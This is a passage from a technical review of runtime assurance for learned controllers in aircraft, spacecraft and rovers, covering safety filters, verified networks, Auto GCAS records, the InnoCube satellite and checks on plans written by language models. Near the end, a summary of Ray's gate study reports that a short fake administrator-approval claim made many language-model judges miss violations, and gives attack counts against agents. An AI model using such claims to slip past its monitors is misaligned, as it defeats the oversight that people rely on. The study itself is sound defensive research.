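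The most consistent results came from training with a penalty and no filter, which is possible only where violations during training do no harm. Where training must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty for each intervention. They also found that switches worked better than optimising filters during training, probably because a switch intervenes later and lets the controller experience more varied situations. The best filter for training may therefore not be the best for operation.

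### Newer results on training

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) examines some of the same questions as that study but doesn't replicate it. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to hold it, since less frequent commands save computing and communication. If the filter predicts that the next state will be unsafe, it substitutes the command from a conventional control law and the shortest holding time. The tasks are to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart and hover a quadrotor that moves in a plane. Each trained controller is tested in 100 runs.

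The best controllers held each command for an average of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.28 seconds on the three tasks, compared with 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08 seconds for a conventional timing rule. The filter was active only 0.04 per cent of the time for the best cart-pole controllers, and never for those trained with the SAC algorithm. In runs without interventions, switching the filter off would have changed nothing. However, seeing no interventions in 100 runs shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the filter intervenes in at most 3 per cent of runs.

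Removing the filter made performance worse. Average holding times fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the controllers held the plant less closely to its target. Haroon and colleagues also tried a method with no filter that limits violations only on average. Its holding times were 21 to 52 per cent shorter than with the filter, and its violation rate reached 35 per cent. In the docking study, by contrast, a simple penalty worked about as well as a filter.

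The two studies also got different results for training algorithms. PPO learns only from runs of the current controller, while SAC also reuses older ones. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more from a filter than SAC did. On Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, PPO either kept choosing the shortest holding time or kept triggering the filter. The penalties may explain part of the difference. Haroon and colleagues deducted 100 points of reward for each intervention. Hamilton and colleagues had deducted only 1 point on their pendulum task and left the effect of the penalty's size for later work. Neither study gives a general rule for training an aircraft's controller.

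In a further test, a quadrotor free to move in three dimensions held each command for an average of 0.30 seconds, and the fallback law never took over. The runs therefore did not show whether the fallback would have worked, and its proof fails at the shortest holding time used.

### Training a controller that can be verified

Engineers can change the training instead of adding a filter, so that a verifier can handle the finished controller. Mandal, Newell and colleagues did this for docking in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), alongside the certificate method described earlier. They cut each of the network's two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, replaced smooth activation functions with ReLUs and trained from starting points within 5 metres instead of 150. They also changed the reward to favour moving directly towards the target.

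They then tried to prove that, from every state in a region, either the distance to the target or the speed must decrease within a certain number of steps. For the original network, verification was slow and often found counterexamples. In one, the spacecraft started less than a metre from the target and moved steadily away before turning back. For the new network, they took a region 50 metres square, with speeds of up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction, and divided it into 71 parts. The verifier proved the property in all of them, using 1 to 12 steps and a little under four hours of computing in total.

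This shows that the spacecraft can't move away forever while it stays inside the region. It doesn't prove that the spacecraft docks, because Mandal and colleagues did not prove that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it approaches the target. They also tried several kinds of reachability analysis, but none succeeded.

### A verified racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) compared proofs with runs of a real racing car built at about one-tenth scale. The car drives along a hallway and round a right-angled corner. Its only sensor is a lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest wall along many laser rays. A neural network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second. The throttle stays constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

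The proof had to show that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to round the corner and get roughly halfway down the next hallway. Ivanov and colleagues used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3, to train twelve networks with 21 lidar rays as input. To keep the reachable sets small, they divided the starting strip into strips half a centimetre wide, and into narrower ones if the proof failed.

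The verification tool proved ten of the twelve networks safe. The slowest took more than six hours per narrow strip on average. A small network with 41 rays passed in 98 of 100 strips, and in the other two the computation had not finished after 24 hours. A larger network with 41 rays and both networks with 61 failed. The lidar has 1,081 rays. Extra rays lengthen the computation because a small uncertainty about the car's position can change which wall a ray hits, and the tool must follow every combination. The network itself accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time.

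Ivanov and colleagues then ran each of the twelve networks in a real hallway, ten times with its reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Strip width in the proof | Safe runs out of 10, surfaces covered | Safe runs out of 10, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG | 64 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG | 64 | no proof | 10 | 8 |
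| DDPG | 128 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG | 128 | no proof | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in this setting. The results support their model of the car and hallway, but don't show that verified networks were safer than unverified ones. The verified networks were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. The test was also easier to satisfy than the property proved, since a run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

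In the unmodified hallway, only 72 of the 120 runs were safe, and one verified network went from nine safe runs to none. When a shiny surface reflects a laser ray away, the lidar reports open space in that direction, and the model used for the proof did not include this effect.

The TD3 networks did much better, with 50 safe runs out of 60 compared with 22 for DDPG. The verifier had also proved all six TD3 networks using the widest strips, so networks that are easy to verify may be less sensitive to their inputs. However, the one DDPG network proved with strips of that width was safe in only two runs.

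Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. Four networks had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten real runs. With the rays deleted, they were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs, respectively. Even with this fault model, Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that was robust to the missing rays.

In their next study, *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues extended the proof to longer tracks. They trained a separate network for each of five track segments: a straight, two ordinary turns and two sharp ones. They proved that the car gets through each segment safely and leaves it in a state from which it can start any other, so the proof covers every track built from these segments. They tested this only on a simulated car, so the problem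 of reflections remains open. Inaccurate models have also caused filters to fail in hardware tests, as in the *RAYA* drone flights.

### Designing the tests

Simulation is well suited to measuring how a controller and a monitor affect each other, because engineers can run each scenario twice, with the same starting state and gusts, once with the monitor and once without. An intervention is a false alarm if the run without the monitor ended safely, and the difference in completion time is the delay it caused. Runs without the monitor also show whether the controller depends on it. The docking results show that engineers should count violations in these runs as well as successes.

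Rare failures are much harder to measure. Each of He and Schumann's taxi runs took about three minutes, because the simulator works in real time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails would take three million runs without a failure, or about 17 years on one simulator. Their analysis tool therefore chooses each new test near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This finds failures sooner, but the share of these tests that fail is not the same as the failure rate in service.

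Running more simulations won't reveal an error that the simulator and the proof share. In the docking study, the simulated spacecraft followed the same linear equations that the filter used for its predictions, so the tests could reveal a programming mistake but not an error in those equations. Engineers can reduce this problem by testing in a simulator that differs from the proof's model. Haroon and colleagues, for example, varied the mass of the plant by 30 per cent either way.

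In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) say that the things a filter on a military aircraft would need besides its mathematical proof include higher-fidelity simulation, checks that the simulation is valid, and a reviewed table of limits on disturbances. Checks on a simulation have to cover the conditions in which its model is most likely to be wrong. Ivanov and colleagues compared lidar readings from their parked car with the model, and more than 90 per cent agreed to within 5 centimetres. But they excluded rays that the walls had reflected away, and such missing rays caused most of the later crashes.

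## Flight tests and service records

Flights involve real air, sensors and actuators, so they can expose an error that a proof and a simulator share. The best-known monitor that can take over an aircraft is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16s. It monitors a human pilot, so its record supports the monitor-and-fallback architecture but is weak evidence about learned controllers. Learned controllers have also flown, but their published records are much less extensive.

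### How Auto GCAS decides

The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile it builds from onboard elevation data. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times gravity until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Because the system waits until the last moment, its prediction has to account for the height the pull-up will use.

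A simple formula gives a rough figure for that height. At constant speed v, in a dive at angle γ, a pull of n times gravity with the wings level uses

(v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

At 900 feet per second in a 60-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 2,960 feet of altitude during a 5 G pull, plus another 780 feet for each second it spends rolling upright or waiting. At 4 G, the pull alone would take about 3,880 feet, so a recovery timed for 5 G would start too late.

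Auto GCAS is designed to act late. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists its three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first forbids manoeuvres beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second lets pilots fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without interruption. Because preventing collisions comes third, the designers accepted some loss of protection to avoid disturbing a pilot who is in control. The system warns the pilot before it acts and hands back control afterwards. The pilot can also override it, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

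### The recovery of May 2016

On 5 May 2016 a trainee pilot from an allied air force was practising combat manoeuvres over Arizona in an F-16. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 G and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive that, according to Hobbs and colleagues, took the aircraft from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another F-16, radioed "recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

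Ocho told Thuloweit that he woke to the instructor's voice, saw the ground coming fast and immediately began to pull up. The system had already started the recovery, and Lockheed Martin says his pull added to it. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, while Shapiro reports that it descended to under 4,400 feet. Both can be right if Shapiro's figure is the height above sea level and the ground there was at about 1,400 feet or higher.

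The instructor did not know at first whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft. He found out from the recording of the head-up display after the flight.

### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in 12 incidents since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it, has lower official figures. Its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an earlier AFRL statement listed 10 and 11, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The counts probably differ because the sources were written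 at different times.

Some of the pilots the system saved were conscious. In the first save, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before the jet would have hit the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, which is not always obvious. In December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. It had no Auto GCAS, but he woke when another pilot called him and recovered by himself, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Some of the pilots on the official list might also have woken in time. This seems unlikely for Ocho, since Shapiro puts him less than four seconds from impact.

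Calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 crashes of controllable American F-16s into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is about 2.6 crashes a year, while twelve saves in roughly twelve years is one a year. The gap does not show that the system misses most collisions, because the number of aircraft, their flying hours and the share fitted with the system all changed. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but the number of saves alone cannot confirm this.

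A monitor also cannot help if the fault that disables the pilot's instruments disables it too. On 6 January 2026 Taiwan lost an F-16V over the sea at night, after the pilot reported that his mission computer had failed and that he could not see his flight path or altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes the calls for Auto GCAS that followed, but a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system takes data from the same mission computer and would not have worked either.

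Even a perfect record with pilots would apply only partly to a learned controller. Pilots avoid the ground on their own, so the system rarely has to act, but in the docking experiments, controllers trained under a filter without a penalty triggered it more than 200 times per run. Pilots can also come to depend on the system. In AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, an officer testing the F-35's version warned against using it "as a crutch". A learned controller can't follow such a warning, so engineers have to build the equivalent into its training.

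### Learned controllers in aircraft

NASA flew a modified F-15 with an adaptive neural controller, similar to the one Tiwari analysed, as part of the Intelligent Flight Control System project. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet call the prototype's flights successful in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (2010), but they do not report flight hours, interventions or limits on the network's authority. They also warn that it is hard to bound the worst-case behaviour of a network that changes during flight.

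Their own study concerns a research model of the controller from 2001. They ran 487 ten-second simulations, varying eight settings of the conventional controller and three learning rates. In slightly more than half, an output became "not a number", the value a computer gives for an undefined calculation. This never happened when they repeated the runs without the networks. A model checker ran out of memory on the complete loop, so they gave it only the network for roll, with inputs recorded from a failed run. The checker traced the failure to an exponential function with no limit on its input, and adding a limit fixed the fault.

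Nobody had planted the fault, and Thompson and colleagues don't claim that it was in the software that flew. How often it appeared depended on the settings. When one roll setting was between 0.54 and 0.60, more than 90 per cent of runs failed, compared with about half at other values. Successful flights with one group of settings would therefore have been poor evidence that the software worked with another.

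The evidence for the X-62A, an experimental aircraft based on the F-16, is second-hand. *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, 2026) summarises a Defense One report that Air Force test pilots used onboard AI to evade a simulated missile. The summary does not cover what the software was allowed to control, the hours flown or whether a pilot had to intervene, so it is evidence only that the demonstration took place.

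Shield AI, which sells autonomy software called Hivemind, has described three flights of a runtime-assurance system. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, says that in June 2025 a processor carried on a Cessna 170 issued "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain. In August, aboard a remote-controlled aircraft, Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain and the monitor intervened. In November, a Bearhawk 5 flew four encounters with other traffic, and one in which traffic on the right and terrain made a climbing left turn the only option.

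Of these flights, only the August one is described as having the monitor supervise the autonomy software. Logan doesn't say whether the part of Hivemind that planned the route was a trained network, and he gives no figures for flight hours, attempts or failures. The flights make it credible that the monitor can work, but they don't show how reliably.

### A learned controller in orbit

The best-documented flights of a learned controller were on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite about 520 kilometres up. For *LeLaR* (2025), Djebko, Baumann and colleagues trained a network in simulation to turn the satellite to a commanded orientation. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers, such as the pointing error and rotation rates, and sets the torque of three reaction wheels. Speeding up a wheel turns the satellite in the opposite direction.

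The team gave the network much less authority than the hardware allows. The wheels can reach 16,400 revolutions per minute, but the software capped them at 1,500 on two axes and 700 on the third and limited their acceleration to less than a third of the maximum. An independent monitor, the Safety Cage, switched the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis. Sessions without an operator in contact could last at most 15 minutes.

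The fallback was to do nothing, which was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling.

If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, running a wheel up to its speed limit turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second on two axes and 24 on the third, its long axis. The long axis therefore needs the rate check as well as the wheel limit. The team began with a stricter limit of 500 revolutions per minute, under which the wheel could have turned the satellite at only about 17 degrees per second on that axis.

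The first test took place on 30 October 2025, during a pass over the ground station. The controller brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for another 276 seconds. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) gives the same date and time and calls the test a world first.

The team had trained that network without a limit on rotation rate, so it could have triggered the Safety Cage on a longer turn. They therefore trained it further with a penalty for exceeding 10 degrees per second. On 17 December the new version made seven turns in one session and reached the 1-degree target each time. The Safety Cage cannot have shut it down before it reached the target, because an operator would then have had to reset the system.

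The real satellite was harder to control than the simulated one. The seven turns took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 in simulation. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and their measured speeds could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. Training had included neither fault, so the controller's success is better evidence of robustness than success in a flight that matched the simulator would have been.

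InnoCube's conventional controller reached the 1-degree target in only three of the same seven turns, but its designers had tuned it for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. Djebko and colleagues do not present the result as a direct contest. Both controllers relied on gyroscopes alone to measure the turns, so slow drift in them would move the satellite away from its true target without appearing in the reported error.

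### What flight hours can prove

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). A rate that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time can be ruled out with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves

λ < ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

| Hours without failure | Highest rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per hour |
| 141 | 1 in 47 hours |
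| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 hours |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion hours |

The InnoCube sessions of 30 October and 8, 13 and 17 December total less than an hour, so they belong in the first row. The last row is the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophic failures, which requires 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need some 340,000 years to log those hours, and 600 F-16s each flying 250 hours a year would need 20,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli gave the classic version of this argument, for life-critical software in general.

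Retraining a learned controller produces a new controller, so the old hours count towards its record only if engineers can show that the change doesn't matter. The hours also have to come from the conditions in which the controller will work, because engineers would learn little about its failure rate in storms from a million hours in calm air.

Monitors are easier to test because test pilots can trigger them deliberately. Shapiro reports 103 test flights of Auto GCAS, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 141 flight hours and about 1,600 recoveries, apparently for the same campaign. If the recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, 1,670 successes without a failure would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 emergencies.

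If a learned controller flew under a monitor with that record, crashes would stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour only if the controller needed rescuing less than once in about 1.8 million hours. Showing this would take about 5.4 million hours without a rescue, which is far less than 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying continuously could accumulate that in a little over seven months. The two results together would hold with at least 90 per cent confidence.

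The weak point is the assumption that the test dives are a fair sample. Test pilots choose dives that they expect the system to handle, with working sensors and an accurate map, so 1,670 clean recoveries are little evidence of how it would perform in emergencies that begin with a shared sensor fault.

### What public records leave out

Published flights are also a biased sample. Suppose twenty teams each test a controller with an even chance of failing, and only the successful ones issue a press release. The public hears of about ten successes and no failures. Djebko and colleagues mention an earlier project that planned to try reinforcement learning for attitude control on OPS-SAT, a European satellite, but its full closed-loop control never got beyond simulation and ground tests. Their paper covers this in one sentence, while the Würzburg success had its own press release.

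Records of near misses are even easier to lose. A crash leaves wreckage and usually prompts an investigation, but an unwanted pull-up that the pilot overrides may be recorded only as a line in a squadron's files. Thuloweit mentions that testers were working on fixes for Auto GCAS problems found in the field, but does not describe them. The May 2016 recovery became famous partly because the Air Force declassified the video.

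Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of how analysts read the accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the study behind that decision and found that it contained no flying hours, the denominator needed to calculate accident rates. He obtained the hours, checked the accident reports again and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated. Within a year he was presenting the case for installing the system.

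## Controllers that output plans or text

InnoCube's network outputs three torques, and ordinary software can cap each of them. A language model given a similar job outputs text. *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control* (2026) describes a model that has to stop a tumbling spacecraft in five seconds by writing an explanation followed by ten torque vectors. If the text contains exactly ten vectors of three numbers each, a program can extract them and compare every number with the hardware limits. If the model writes nine vectors, or a word where a number should be, the program has to reject the text.

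Other language models output plans, such as "approach the target, circle it for two orbits, then back away". A numeric range cannot bound a plan, because the effect of each instruction depends on the spacecraft's state and on the instructions before it. Engineers therefore translate the text into a fixed vocabulary of typed actions. Each action has a name, parameters with stated units and ranges, preconditions, and expected effects. Stating the units prevents a thrust of 5 pounds-force (22 newtons) from being read as 5 newtons. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* describes SELENE, a system whose contracts also give each action a safety envelope.

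### Trusting the translation

*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a spacecraft that inspects another. A language model turns the operator's command into a mission record and leaves blank whatever the command doesn't specify. Planning software fills the blanks, using 13 kinds of manoeuvre between five regions around the target, and an optimisation program computes the trajectory. Nobody could list every command an operator might type, but with two or three manoeuvres per plan and five possible durations for each, there are 49,350 plans, which a computer can list.

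A wrong translation can pass every later check. If the operator asks for two orbits and the record contains three, the optimiser finds a safe trajectory for the wrong mission. To measure such errors, Takubo and colleagues wrote a program that generated 300 commands from known records. The strongest language models recovered the record exactly for 98 per cent of commands. A small model scored 75 per cent on a set of 100, and 88 per cent after a verifier had sent its answers back for up to two revisions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* reports that allowing five revisions brought no further gain, and that errors with a valid structure can pass the verifier. The commands came from the team's own templates, and real operators may phrase theirs less predictably.

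A language model can also drop a safety limit when it translates an operator's command. Suppose the default keep-out zone around the target is 30 metres, the operator asks for 50, and the model misses this. The later checks then enforce only 30. OrbitTAMP adds the command's limits to the default ones, so a translation error can lose an extra restriction but can't remove a default.

*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) describes a system that encodes the command as a list of numbers instead of a typed record. The list guides a trajectory-generating network while a monitor runs in parallel. An engineer can't pick out a detail such as "three orbits" from these numbers the way they could from a typed record.

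### A plan that works in only one order

Suppose a spacecraft has to fire its thruster and then transmit a report on the burn. Its battery holds 30 watt-hours and must never fall below 20. It may transmit only while its antenna points within 1 degree of Earth, and the antenna is now 0.5 degrees off. After allowing for solar power, the actions have these effects:

- a slew uses 2 watt-hours and points the antenna exactly at Earth;
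- a burn uses 3 watt-hours and leaves the antenna 3 degrees off;
- a transmission uses 4 watt-hours.

Taken alone, each action obeys both rules.

| Plan | Antenna error during transmission | Final charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slew, fire, transmit | 3° | 21 Wh | breaks the pointing rule |
| Slew, fire, slew, transmit | 0° | 19 Wh | breaks the power rule |
| Fire, slew, transmit | 0° | 21 Wh | obeys both rules |

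A monitor that tests each action just before it starts would block the transmission in "slew, fire, transmit", so the spacecraft would obey both rules. But it would already have fired the thruster, leaving only 25 watt-hours. Another slew would leave 23, and transmitting would then leave 19, so the spacecraft would have to recharge before it could report. A check of the whole plan finds the problem while the order can still change.

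The checks on a plan therefore run in this order:

1. A parser rejects any text that doesn't translate into known actions with valid parameters.
2. A monitor tests each action against its preconditions and the envelope.
3. A simulator or model checker runs the whole sequence and tests every state along the way.
4. The same program confirms that a fallback works from each point where the plan might stop.
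5. Flight software or a human operator authorises the plan.

*Satellite Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for satellites. It says engineers should decide in advance which actions need human approval, rather than let the language model decide during operation. It also proposes sending the simulator's error messages back to the model so it can correct the plan. This is useful, but each retry gives the checker another chance to pass a faulty plan. If a checker passes 1 per cent of faulty plans and the model submits 20 of them, the probability that at least one passes is 18 per cent, assuming the checker's errors are independent.

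Simulation and model checking can give different answers in step 3. For example, if a burn may use 3 to 5 watt-hours, a simulation that assumes 3 accepts the plan "fire, slew, transmit", but a model checker that covers the whole range finds that the charge can end at 19.

OrbitTAMP's optimiser includes the kind of check needed in step 4. It requires that if the spacecraft loses control at any planned point, it will drift for a full orbit without entering the keep-out zone. The program tests 50 moments in an orbit of about 92 minutes, or one every 110 seconds, so it could miss a brief incursion between them.

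### Irreversible actions

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rover that takes plans from an untrusted language model. The rover may carry out reversible actions on the planner's assumptions, since a mistake would only waste time. It may take an irreversible action only after measurements have confirmed every precondition.

In one mission, a power unit has failed and the spare module listed in the inventory doesn't work. A good module is in a neighbouring unit that is still live, and pulling it out would permanently damage the connector. The rover needs permission from Earth, which will soon set below the horizon, and getting permission takes about five minutes. If Earth sets in 12 minutes, the rover must send the request within 7. While it waits, the rover removes the failed module, because it can undo that step.

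The rover's software marks each fact as true, false or undecided. After each action, sensors check whether the intended effect occurred. If their readings are inconclusive, the software marks the fact as undecided, even if it was previously marked true or false. The software cannot mark a fact true or false based on the inventory or the planner's output.

Huang and colleagues prove that, if the measurements are correct, the rover never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the rover took no hazardous actions, a result the proof already implied, as in Feng and colleagues' shield tests. When the rover always acted on the planner's assumptions, it took a hazardous action in 7 per cent of trials.

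The completion times are more informative. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 for a rule that verified every precondition of every action. The rover also completed 20 of 21 runs with unforeseen faults, while procedures written in advance completed none. These are the team's own missions, and the guarantee depends on how reliable the sensors are. If each check wrongly confirms a false precondition once in 1,000 times, an action with one false precondition passes once in 1,000 attempts, though an action with five is very unlikely to pass.

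### Glass Box and GURU

*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes a monitor for CubeSats, which are small, standardised satellites. The monitor tests each command against six rules on power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the network's confidence. It then approves the command, blocks it, or flags it and substitutes a safe default.

Seven more rules use temporal logic. For example, the satellite must not run its neural network while the battery is below 20 per cent, and it must report every flagged anomaly to the ground within two orbits. Barma and colleagues say they verified the seven rules against the monitor's specification with the model checker NuSMV and the solver Z3, but the paper includes neither the scripts nor the tools' output.

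The paper's worked example seems to have two problems. Three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow, the network outputs a request to analyse images for wildfires. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts and the satellite would draw 4.22, leaving a margin of −0.02 watts where the rule requires 0.5. The monitor flags the request and postpones it by six minutes, supposedly until after the eclipse. But by then the satellite has been in shadow for only three minutes, and at its altitude of 550 kilometres an eclipse can last about 36. The power rule also compares consumption with the solar supply alone, so no action can satisfy it in shadow. Simulating the postponed plan would have revealed both problems.

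Other parts of the design also do less than claimed. The monitor gives each approved command an "explainability score", the weighted share of the six rules that it satisfies. Approval requires all six, so every approved command scores 1. The proof that checking time doesn't depend on the network's size covers only the final comparisons, not the 20 runs of the network needed to measure its confidence. Barma and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from design and analysis, not hardware measurements.

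In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system their company, MSBAI, built for engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine tests each typed action against hard limits, and a validated physics program or algorithm makes the final decision. The rules engine can veto an action, so a high score on one measure can't make up for a broken limit.

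In the company's tests, GURU set up airflow simulations for unfamiliar aircraft shapes. The share that converged to a solution rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent over 100 cases. The rules layer accounted for 13 percentage points of a separate measure of how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface. GURU also coordinated teams of 200 simulated aircraft. These results show that the arrangement can do useful work, but they don't measure how often the rules engine stops a dangerous action.

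### What a gate can enforce

Before building such a monitor, an engineer needs to know which rules it can enforce. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies software agents that send emails or move money. A program called a gate allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without interfering with compliant behaviour only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can track whether the agent has obeyed it so far. To enforce "never fire after a stop order" on a spacecraft, the gate only has to remember whether a stop order has been given. To enforce "burn at most 2 kilograms of propellant a day", it has to keep a running total of the propellant burned that day.

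Such a gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If it allows a payment, it can't force the agent to confirm, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. It can't enforce "every burn is eventually followed by a report" for the same reason. As with reaching the depot, the remedy is a deadline and a fallback that can meet it.

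Rules can also be hard to analyse. An engineer may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. If the rules use two unlimited counters that go both up and down, no program can always answer this. Ray shows this with the two-counter machine that Schilling and Zimmermann used for neural controllers. The question is decidable if counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, among other restrictions. Total propellant used fits this pattern. Battery charge goes up and down, but a battery has a limited capacity, so an engineer can model its charge with finitely many levels.

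Some rules depend on meaning, such as "never send personal data to a stranger", and for these the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, usually another language model. Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark for software agents. When he calibrated them to miss at most 5 per cent of violations, every one blocked everything. Adding a short claim that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

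Ray also ran an agent with and without gates in 949 episodes each. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it stopped 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the agent's success rate on its tasks fell from 25 to 18 per cent. The lighter gate stopped 12 per cent of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, five attacks succeeded only when the stricter gate was on. Blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, so engineers can't predict a gate's performance from records of the agent running without it. These tests didn't involve vehicles, and a typed rule about battery charge can be checked without interpreting the meaning of text.

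### Human approval on Mars and in a Cessna

A person can also act as the final check if the approval comes before the action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes approvals that can stop an action from records that the reviewer sees only afterwards. Wang tested his record-keeping system on 96 of his own action traces, so the results are weak evidence about other systems, but the distinction applies to any vehicle.

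Perseverance's operators could review a language model's plans before the rover moved. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, along waypoints chosen by Anthropic's Claude models. The models used orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars.

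Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a specialised format for rover instructions. The human drivers made minor changes. They divided the route more finely at a narrow corridor because images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples beside it. The review therefore added information that rerunning the plan with the same data could not have added.

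Two successful drives show that the process can work, but at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 78 per cent. The drives also did not test the model alone, because the replica, the drivers and the rover's own obstacle avoidance all helped keep the rover safe.

In an aircraft, the pilot has much less time for such a review. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a test flight in a Cessna Caravan, where Merlin Labs' system used a language model to interpret an instruction from a mock air traffic controller. The test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to a new course. A pilot who has heard the same instruction can check the system's interpretation as well as the proposed turn. CNN reports the company's claim of hundreds of test flights, but not how often pilots rejected a proposal or whether they missed any bad ones.

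### Specifications written by language models

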